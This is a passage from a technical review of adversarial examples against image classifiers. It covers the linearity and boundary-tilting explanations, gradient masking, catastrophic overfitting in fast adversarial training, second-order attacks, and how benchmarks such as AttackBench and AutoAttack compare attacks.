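Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the early success of single gradient steps that trained networks are close to linear over distances the size of an adversarial perturbation. They added that many tiny changes add up when a model has many inputs. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject this as an explanation of why adversarial examples exist.

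Tanay and Griffin point out that the score w·x can grow with the number of inputs just as the effect of the perturbation does, leaving their ratio unchanged. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side and trained a linear support vector machine on each size. This classifier places a flat boundary as far as it can from both classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, Tanay and Griffin needed perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which are nearly equal root-mean-square changes per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155.

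The argument depends on how the weights relate to the images. If the weights line up with a pattern in the images, as they do in this experiment, w·x grows in proportion to the number of inputs n. If their signs are random relative to the image, w·x typically grows only in proportion to √n, while the perturbation's effect still grows in proportion to n, so larger inputs make a classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin's result is therefore consistent with both the later finding that strong regularisation removes the effect of image size and the results for untrained networks.

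Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by constructing two classes of images that a linear model separates without having any. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The support vector machine gives the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. An attacker who follows the gradient to the boundary therefore turns the right half grey, and people also see this image as halfway between the classes.

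Their own explanation is that natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the images barely vary, bringing it close to them without changing how the classifier labels them. Suppose one class lies at (1, 0), the other lies at (−1, 0), and the classifier uses the sign of x₁ + tx₂. It labels both classes correctly for every t, but the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary falls from 1 at t = 0 to 1/√101, or about 0.1, at t = 10.

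In experiments with support vector machines, weak regularisation allowed the decision boundary to tilt strongly. Very strong regularisation pushed it towards the boundary of a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training also removes the tilt.

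The two sides disagree about why the boundary is close, but a linear attack can work under either account. The tilted classifier has a linear score, so its gradient gives the shortest perturbation exactly. Tanay and Griffin's evidence weakens the claim that a large number of inputs is enough to make a model vulnerable, but it doesn't affect the use of gradients to find the nearby boundary.

### One gradient step in a random network

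Bubeck and colleagues prove that linearisation works for a whole class of networks. Their network has d inputs, k hidden units and one output whose sign is the label:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x),

where ψ is the activation function. The entries of each weight vector w_j are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, each a_j is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and x has length √d.

For smooth activation functions, with high probability, the output f(x) is at most of constant size, the length of its gradient is roughly constant, and the curvature H is at most of order 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. The ratio H|f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂², which governs the error of the linear distance, therefore shrinks towards zero as d grows. A single step of constant length, along the gradient if f(x) is negative and against it if f(x) is positive, then changes the output's sign. The step's length is 1/√d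 times the length of x, up to a constant factor.

The proof for smooth activations requires a bounded slope that changes at a bounded rate, and it allows any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. ReLU needs a separate proof because its gradient can jump within a very short distance. That proof requires more than about d log² d hidden units and fewer than roughly exp(d^0.24), so it excludes widths close to d. For ReLU, a step in the direction Σ a_j w_j would also work, and since this direction does not depend on the input, it gives a universal perturbation for the random network.

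Later proofs cover more networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers a wider range of activation functions and gives an explicit rate for those with bounded slope. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that one gradient step of constant length changes the label of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. They assume a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, although they conjecture that the result also holds for it.

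Only part of the argument for random weights carries over to trained networks. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers networks trained on data that lie in a linear subspace. Training adds only linear combinations of the training inputs to each first-layer weight vector, so the vector's component orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value. Small perturbations orthogonal to the subspace can change the predicted label. This result also supports Tanay and Griffin, since the decision boundary is close to the data in directions where the data do not vary at all.

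### Gradients that carry no information

A linear attack fails completely if the gradient is zero, and saturated units are a common cause. For example, the slope of the sigmoid function at z = 20 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(20) to 1, so calculating the slope as σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) gives exactly zero, and no gradient passes through the unit.

The cross-entropy also saturates when a model is almost certain of its answer. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) tests two remedies, dividing the logits by a constant and computing the loss for a wrong label, such as the second most likely one. The loss for a wrong label is high at the original image, so its gradient does not vanish.

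Some defences make gradients useless without moving the class boundary away from the image. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that cause it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three kinds:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable.
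- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence changes the network or the image at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence feeds the image through a network many times in a row, which has the same effect as a very deep network.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. The output stays constant under tiny changes and jumps at the rounding thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can apply the rounding in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. This gives a gradient that shows which way to move the pixels, although it is not the true derivative. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

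Athalye and colleagues developed techniques for all three kinds of gradient masking and circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined from a single 2018 conference. The linearised distance would have been misleading for such defences, because a masked gradient makes the ratio of margin to gradient very large.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also arise unintentionally during training. Adversarial training with N steps of PGD needs N forward and backward passes to perturb each image, so researchers would like to use FGSM, which needs only one of each. A model trained with FGSM often resists both attacks at first. Then, within a single pass through the data, it can lose all its resistance to PGD while becoming more resistant to FGSM. This is called catastrophic overfitting.

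In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured gradient alignment in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the loss gradient at a random point in the ball around it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within the ball.

| Measurement on test images | Before | After |
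|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so a single linear step was nearly as good as repeated steps. Afterwards, the gradients at nearby points were almost perpendicular, and the FGSM direction was of little use to the attacker.

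A curved loss explains how both accuracies in the table can be right. Suppose that after a step of s brightness levels in the FGSM direction, the loss is

C(s) = 0.5 + 0.4s − 0.055s².

At s = 8, the linear formula predicts a loss of 3.7, but the true loss is 0.18, which is lower than on the original image. The loss peaks at 1.23 when s is about 3.6. Training uses only the perturbation at s = 8, where the model already does well, so it does not address the higher loss between s = 0 and s = 8.

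*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the term "abnormal adversarial examples" for training images whose loss falls when the attack should raise it. A few of them appear before the collapse, and penalizing them during training prevents it. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was still high at the larger step of 6/255, as one would expect if the loss peaks close to the image.

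Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so small perturbations switched many ReLU units on. When they set this filter to zero, the gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deeper networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

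### Keeping the loss linear during training

Starting FGSM from a random point was a common remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute its benefit to shorter perturbations rather than to the supposed increase in the variety of training images. With the recommended settings and a budget of 8/255, a random start reduces the perturbation's typical ℓ2 length to that of an ordinary FGSM step of about 7/255. The curvature bound grows with the square of this length, so it falls by about a fifth.

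They tested this explanation by removing the randomness and shortening the step. When they stopped training before any collapse, FGSM with a step of 8/255 produced a model with 36.35% accuracy under PGD. A step of 7/255 gave 45.35%, nearly the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Models trained with a random start still collapsed at a budget of 10/255.

Their own method, GradAlign, makes the loss more linear directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

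1 − cos(∇C(x), ∇C(x + η)),

with a new random η from the ℓ∞ ball each time. FGSM training with this penalty did not collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255. The penalty contains gradients, so training has to differentiate through them, which made it about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, so the penalty was unnecessary there.

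Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse at intervals of a few dozen batches. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell within about 75 batches. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions had fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before that. After the collapse, accuracy under a weak attack of three small PGD steps rose to as much as 86%, so a short PGD test can miss the failure.

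Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier batches, which stayed robust. On the straight path from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost between 69% and 77% of its value. Minimising the training loss therefore did almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan resets the weights to their average when robustness on held-out images drops. This prevented the collapse in every run of a method that also penalises differences between the outputs for original and perturbed images, but it failed with plain FGSM training, where the average also drifts.

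Other recent work tries to explain the failure by what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed model had lost nearly all the features that several classes share. It compared one model from before the collapse with one from after, which cannot show whether this loss causes the failure or results from it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to react to a hidden trigger pattern. The trigger in this case would be the FGSM perturbation.

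### What second-order information adds and costs

An attacker can include the curvature by using a quadratic approximation:

C(x + η) ≈ C(x) + ∇C·η + ½ηᵀQη,

where the Hessian matrix Q contains the second derivatives for every pair of inputs. This helps most where the gradient is zero. The linear term then vanishes, and if Q has a positive eigenvalue, the best ℓ2 perturbation follows the eigenvector with the largest one.

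DeepFool missed the two closest boundary points for the earlier margin 1 − η₁ − 2η₂², but minimising the norm with a quadratic approximation finds both. This approximation includes the curvature in the second input, where the Hessian has an entry of −4, and it is exact here because the margin is itself quadratic.

For images, the full Hessian is too large to work with. A photograph with 150,528 inputs has a Hessian with about 23 billion entries, which take up some 90 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) notes that the computation needed to find the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Its proposed attack avoids computing the matrix by averaging gradients at randomly shifted copies of the image.

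Often the attacker needs only the product of Q with one direction v, and two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Qv ≈ (∇C(x + hv) − ∇C(x)) / h, for a small number h.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) uses this difference to avoid work that grows with the square of the image size, but it computes two gradients per step instead of one. *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022) combines several such products to approximate Newton's step, Q⁻¹∇C, in a subspace with a twentieth of the original dimensions. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* uses curvature only to choose a starting point for PGD, and this choice takes two extra backward passes.

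The logits of a ReLU network are linear within each region, so the difference between their gradients at two points is zero when the step h between them is very small. The difference reflects curvature only if h is long enough to cross boundaries between regions. Computing it also takes two gradient evaluations, which are enough for two steps of PGD, and PGD responds to changes in the gradient without modeling the curvature. Second-order information is therefore most useful where the first gradient is zero or where the attacker can take only one step.

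Fast adversarial training allows only one step, and Teymourian and colleagues found a way to obtain the curvature almost for free. If p is the sign vector of the gradient and the loss is quadratic along p, the slope changes at a constant rate. Let ρ be the slope after a trial step of size α, divided by the slope at the start. The loss then peaks at a step size of

α* = α / (1 − ρ), if ρ is less than 1.

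In the curved example, the slope is 0.4 at the start and −0.48 at s = 8. The ratio ρ is therefore −1.2, and the formula gives 8/2.2, or about 3.6, which is where the loss peaks. The training method SORA needs no additional pass to get the second slope, because the weight update already runs backpropagation on the perturbed image. That slope is computed too late to use on the current batch, so SORA uses a running average of ρ to calculate α* for the next batch, with a fixed constant in place of α in the formula. It then draws each input's step size at random between zero and α*.

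On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step in all but a few early batches, so the curvature made little difference. On PathMNIST, a collection of small medical images, it kept adjusting the step. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step, and AAER penalises abnormal adversarial examples.

| Training method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
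|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.42% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 1.89% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 35.54% | 18.56% |

SORA's advantage is very large on PathMNIST but only 1.4 percentage points over AAER on ImageNet-100. Teymourian and colleagues used fixed settings for every method, which favours a method that adjusts itself, though they report that searching for better settings did not fix the other methods' poor results on PathMNIST without harming them elsewhere. Removing the curvature-based step size from SORA reduced its accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

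## How the attacks compare in experiments

The papers introducing DeepFool, FAB and SuperDeepFool each report that their own attack beat earlier ones. These results are hard to compare because each group chose its own networks, settings and amount of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) argue that these differences make published comparisons too optimistic and may unfairly favour one attack.

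### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Two attacks should be compared on the same trained network and images, with perturbations measured in the same norm and pixel scale. If the attacks limit the size of the perturbation, the limit should be the same too. They should also use the same amount of computation, which is harder to arrange because some attacks do more work per step. A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A DeepFool round on a ten-class problem needs the gradients of nine gaps between class scores, so 50 rounds can take several times as much computation as 50 PGD steps. Benchmarks therefore count queries, the total number of forward and backward passes.

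The step count should include restarts, since five runs of 100 steps take as much computation as one run of 500. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some attacks restart internally or search for good settings, which gives them an unfair advantage over attacks that do neither. Similarly, if one attack uses a step size tuned to the network and its rival uses a default, the result may depend more on the tuning than on the attacks.

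Attack software differs in which perturbation it returns. Many libraries return the last one, but FMN's last perturbation, for example, may fail even if an earlier one succeeded. The AttackBench software keeps the best perturbation found within the query limit.

### Fooling ratio, median distance and the whole curve

The fooling ratio counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The attack success rate, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues define it, is a share of all images, so an image that the network already misclassified counts as a success. If a network classifies 90% of images correctly and an attack changes half of those to a wrong label, the fooling ratio is 50%, the success rate is 55% and the robust accuracy is 45%. Papers that report different measures can appear to disagree about the same result.

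All three measures depend on the budget. To see how much this matters, suppose two attacks find perturbations of these sizes for five correctly classified images, in brightness levels out of 255:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

With a budget of 2, attack A succeeds on two images and attack B on none. With a budget of 5, A succeeds on two and B on three, and with a budget of 8, A succeeds on five and B on three. B has the lower median distance (5 compared with 6), but A has the lower average (4.8 compared with 6.2).

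A curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size contains all of this information. The result at one budget is a point on the curve, and the median distance is roughly the size at which the curve falls to one half. The area under the curve equals the average distance, if images that the network misclassifies from the start count as zero. A stronger attack gives a lower curve. The true curve may be lower still, because an attack may not find the smallest successful perturbation.

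### The 2018 classification tests

Balda and colleagues tested GNM on four undefended networks. Two classified MNIST digits: a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 units, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. The other two, NIN and a 40-layer DenseNet, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The group compared GNM with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool with at most 50 rounds, and random changes of ε or −ε to every pixel. They plotted each attack's fooling ratio against its ℓ∞ budget.

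In these plots, GNM did better than FGSM with a single step, and the iterative GNM did better than DeepFool. Balda and colleagues reported in their second paper that the iterative GNM also did better than PGD. On one network for each dataset, the iterative attacks were not much stronger than the single-step ones. Both papers show the comparison only as curves and give no numbers for the size of the advantage.

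The comparison of GNM with FGSM is the easiest to interpret because the two attacks differ only in their objective, so GNM's advantage must come from using the margin instead of the cross-entropy. Lowering the margin was also stronger on average in Croce and Hein's later tests of repeated attacks on 43 models. A third attack, which lowered only the predicted class's score, did about as well as FGSM, as expected, because the two are equivalent when the scores are softmax probabilities.

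The comparison with PGD supports a narrower conclusion. The second paper by Balda and colleagues describes PGD without the longer steps and the projection of the standard attack. If they ran it that way, its step rule was almost the same as that of the iterative GNM. The result would then be further evidence for using the margin as an objective, but it would not show that GNM beats PGD with its usual steps. Balda and colleagues say that PGD may still be the better choice for adversarial training.

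DeepFool was at a different disadvantage because it works without a budget, so an image counted as a failure if its perturbation was even slightly too large. Later work found that these perturbations extend past the decision boundary, which suggests that shortening them would have turned some of the failures into successes.

Balda and colleagues also compared the four networks by three measures of robustness:

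| Network | Test error | Average relative size of DeepFool's perturbation | Average margin divided by gradient norm | Budget at which DeepFool fools over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

All three measures rank the networks in the same order, and Balda and colleagues call the results coherent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three measures come from DeepFool, much of the variation is between the two datasets, and each dataset has only two networks to rank.

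The first two measures also have different scales. The first divides each perturbation by the ℓ∞ norm of the image, which is its largest pixel value, while the second does not. A perturbation of 0.01 therefore counts as 0.02 under the first measure if the image's largest pixel value is 0.5. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the first measure is about three times the second. The scaling, the curvature of the scores, and DeepFool's unnecessarily long perturbations could each account for part of this difference, but the table does not separate their effects.

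DenseNet made fewer than half as many errors as NIN on unaltered images but was easier to fool by every measure, so high accuracy did not imply robustness. If pixels run from 0 to 1, DenseNet's budget of 0.010 is about two and a half brightness levels out of 255. Researchers now usually test CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. At that size, DeepFool would already fool both CIFAR-10 networks on more than 99% of the images, so a better attack could show almost no advantage. Balda and colleagues published the framework in a signal-processing journal in December 2019, when tests on defended networks were becoming more informative than tests on undefended ones.

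### Attacks with equal query limits

*AttackBench* tests more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its main innovation is a score called optimality, which compares each attack with the best result from any tested attack. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation found by any attack. The sizes of these perturbations give a combined curve, the frontier, which is at least as low as any single attack's curve.

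Let a₀ be the network's accuracy on unaltered images and E the perturbation size at which the frontier reaches zero. If S is the area under an attack's curve between 0 and E, and S* the area under the frontier, the score is

optimality = (a₀E − S) / (a₀E − S*).

In the five-image example, the frontier uses the distances 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, so E is 8 and S* is their average, 4.6. The area is 4.8 for attack A and 5.6 for attack B, where the distances of 9 and 10 are capped at 8. Attack A scores 3.2/3.4, or 94%, and B scores 2.4/3.4, or 71%. For each norm, the benchmark ranks the attacks by their average score over all the networks.

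Cinà, Pintor and colleagues summarise the results for 102 attacks on nine networks, some with defences and some without. Four attacks were consistently among the best:

- σ-zero, which tries to change as few inputs as possible;
- Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack that controls the direction and the length of the perturbation separately;
- Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent (PDPGD), which looks for the smallest perturbation and adjusts the weight it gives to the change of label as it runs;
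- Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size during the run.

DeepFool is not on this list, and the summary gives no score for it. Some high-scoring attacks needed a lot of computation. APGD, for example, needed more than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet. The VFGA attack was very fast because it stops early, but it succeeded less often on the more complex models.

The largest difference in the summary is between two versions of the same attack, APGD, which had an optimality on CIFAR-10 of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues say that such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some other implementations crashed because of faults in their starting points or class labels, and some could not use a separate budget for each image.

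The *AttackBench* project warns that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results. Cinà and colleagues therefore recommend testing a new defence with attacks other than the usual ones.

### Combining several attacks

An attack that is weaker on average can still find the smallest perturbation for some images, as attack B does for the third image in the example. AutoAttack, the usual test for defended networks, combines four attacks for this reason. It runs APGD on the cross-entropy loss and again on the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, followed by FAB, which is based on DeepFool, and Square, which uses no gradients. The set of attacks is fixed, and AutoAttack runs them at a single perturbation budget.

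In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combine attacks to give the whole curve. They start with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks: PDPGD, a related ℓ2 attack called PDGD, FMN, ALMA, DDN, σ-zero and a new version of APGD. A greedy procedure then repeatedly gives more queries to the attack that most increases the combined optimality per added query. Its choices include random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes.

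They selected the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on another 13, using 1,000 images for each network. Each combination came in three sizes, with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Adding up all the runs of each attack in the largest version gives this division of queries:

| Norm | Largest share | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 8,500 | PDPGD, 3,200 | FMN, 300 | – |
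| ℓ1 | New APGD, 9,000 | PDPGD, 2,700 | FMN, 300 | – |
| ℓ2 | PDGD, 6,100 | ALMA, 3,000 | New APGD, 2,900 | – |
| ℓ∞ | New APGD, 7,500 | PDPGD, 3,500 | FMN, 1,000 | – |

These numbers don't rank individual attacks. DDN received no queries here, although it was one of the best attacks in the 2025 summary. An attack can be strong by itself but add little to a group that already succeeds on the same images.

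The pool does not include DeepFool, FAB or SuperDeepFool, so the study does not show where they would rank. The new version of APGD uses DeepFool's central calculation, the linearised distance to the boundary, to set its first budget. It then adjusts the budget as FMN does.

The next table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The AutoAttack averages come from the scores Scionis and colleagues report for each network. The standard budgets differ between the datasets. For ℓ∞, for example, the budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

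| Norm | AutoAttack, average optimality | Combination, average optimality | Combination at least as good over the curve | Combination at least as strong at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.14% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

At the standard ℓ2 budget, the combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack. Under ℓ1 the advantage was 0.6 points, and under ℓ∞ AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points. These differences are small. AutoAttack remains at least as good a choice for a single budget under ℓ∞, the norm researchers test most often.

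The attacks used different amounts of computation. AutoAttack used at most 7,006 queries per image on these networks, and as few as 192 on networks that it fooled easily. The combination always used its full 12,000, but one run covered every perturbation size. To estimate AutoAttack's curve, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten perturbation sizes per network and join the points with straight lines.

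The optimality scores also favour the combinations, because the frontier comes from the same pool of attacks that the combinations draw on, which excludes AutoAttack. A score of 99% therefore means an attack is close to the best result of this pool. A new attack that found much smaller perturbations would move the frontier and lower every existing score.

The studies are not fully independent of the attacks they test. Several researchers behind AttackBench and its 2025 summary also developed σ-zero, and some of FMN's developers worked on the benchmark and on the 2026 combinations. Still, the code is public, so others can repeat the tests, and the comparisons at equal query limits are fairer than most earlier ones. The 2026 pool contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot properly test defences that rely on gradient masking.

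### When the budget decides the winner

Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank the defences at a range of perturbation budgets and found that the order depended heavily on the budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two.

One pair of CIFAR-10 networks shows how this happens. The first was trained against ℓ∞ attacks only, and the second against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first network had an accuracy of 71.1% and the second 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network was more accurate.

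To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each defence's curve by the area for an imaginary best defence, whose distance for each image is the largest found on any real defence. The two networks score 59.5% and 60.4%, so the second is slightly ahead, although it is far behind at the standard budget. The score weights all perturbation sizes equally up to the point where the imaginary best defence fails, including sizes that may be large enough to change what a person sees.

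The choice of norm matters at least as much. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked 16th under ℓ2, and a defence trained against ℓ1 attacks ranked first under ℓ1 but 16th under ℓ∞. A claim that a network is robust is therefore incomplete without the norm.

### Sparse perturbations

The ℓ0 measure counts the inputs that a perturbation changes. It gives no useful gradient, because slightly adjusting an input that has already changed doesn't affect the count. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) replaces the count with a smooth approximation, such as the sum of t²/(t² + σ) over all inputs, where t is the change to each input. With σ = 0.001, each term is 0 for an unchanged input, 0.09 for a change of 0.01 and 0.996 for a change of 0.5, so the sum is close to the number of large changes.

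The attack follows gradients of this kind and, as it runs, removes changes smaller than a threshold, which it adjusts according to whether the label has changed. In its developers' tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it beat all the competing sparse attacks in success rate, perturbation size and efficiency. It also received a large share of the ℓ0 queries in the 2026 combinations, which supports this result, although two of its developers also worked on that study.

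Under an ℓ1 budget, the linear formula concentrates the change on few inputs. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 4 could all go to a handful of the 3,072. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks need such large changes. They kept the ℓ1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to each input:

‖η‖₁ ≤ B and ‖η‖_∞ ≤ c.

The linearised problem remains convex. If we ignore the pixel limits, its solution changes the inputs with the steepest gradients by c each until the budget B is used up. With B = 4 and c = 16/255, it changes about 64 inputs.

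Shirian and colleagues ran APGD, FMN and SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack that changes only the inputs with the largest gradient entries at each step. All three ran for 100 steps on six undefended networks. In each of the 18 cases, the group looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The table gives two of the networks:

| Network | Attack | Success without a cap | Tightest cap | Success with the cap |
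|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD | 96.04% | 16/255 | 92.65% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 90.80% | 32/255 | 88.60% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | FMN | 95.98% | 16/255 | 92.29% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | APGD | 63.50% | 4/255 | 67.25% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SLIDE | 71.12% | 8/255 | 68.25% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | FMN | 76.00% | 16/255 | 74.00% |

In all 18 cases, the tightest cap was at most 32/255. In the median case, the largest change to any input fell by 80%. This may be because a very large change to one pixel goes beyond the range where the gradient predicts its effect, while many small changes stay within it.

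On ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier, APGD's success rate rose from 63.50% without a cap to 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. A cap only narrows the set of allowed perturbations, so it cannot help an attack that always finds the best one. The uncapped search must therefore have missed many successful perturbations. Because this baseline is so weak, a capped attack can easily keep 95% of its success rate.

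Networks with defences gave less consistent results. On an ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, APGD succeeded on 20.79% of images and SLIDE on 6.02% with the same budget. APGD kept less than 95% of its success under every cap. Testing this network only with SLIDE would have overestimated its robustness by almost 15 percentage points.

### Separating the causes of a gain

Shirian and colleagues compared two versions of APGD and FMN, one that applied the cap on the perturbation at every step and one that ran without the cap and clipped the finished perturbation. On ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, applying the cap at every step raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for APGD and 88 for FMN. Both versions used the same objective, so the gain came from the step rule. Clipping at the end discards part of the perturbation, while an attack that meets the cap during the run can move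 the unused budget to other inputs.

More restarts or steps also raise success rates without any other change to the attack. On the same network without a cap, five restarts raised APGD's success rate from 95.58% to 98.08%, and 500 steps instead of 100 raised FMN's from 95.96% to 96.40%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, five runs raised APGD's rate from 88.71% to 92.43% without a cap and from 92.71% to 94.43% with a cap of 64/255, which halved the capped attack's misleading advantage.

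On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, had a success rate of 98.50%, compared with 96.20% for APGD and 95.70% for FMN. APGD reached 98.08% with five restarts, which suggests that much of AutoAttack's advantage comes from running longer rather than from combining attacks. This comparison is only approximate because the restart test used a larger set of images.

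The published results do not separate these causes for the 2026 combinations. The combinations differ from AutoAttack in their attacks, restarts, targeted runs and number of queries, and Scionis and colleagues do not report results for one attack run alone with the same 12,000 queries. The gap between the two versions of APGD, which scored 90.9% and 26%, is similarly hard to explain. If one library uses a different loss or fewer restarts, part of the gap comes from those settings rather than from the implementation.
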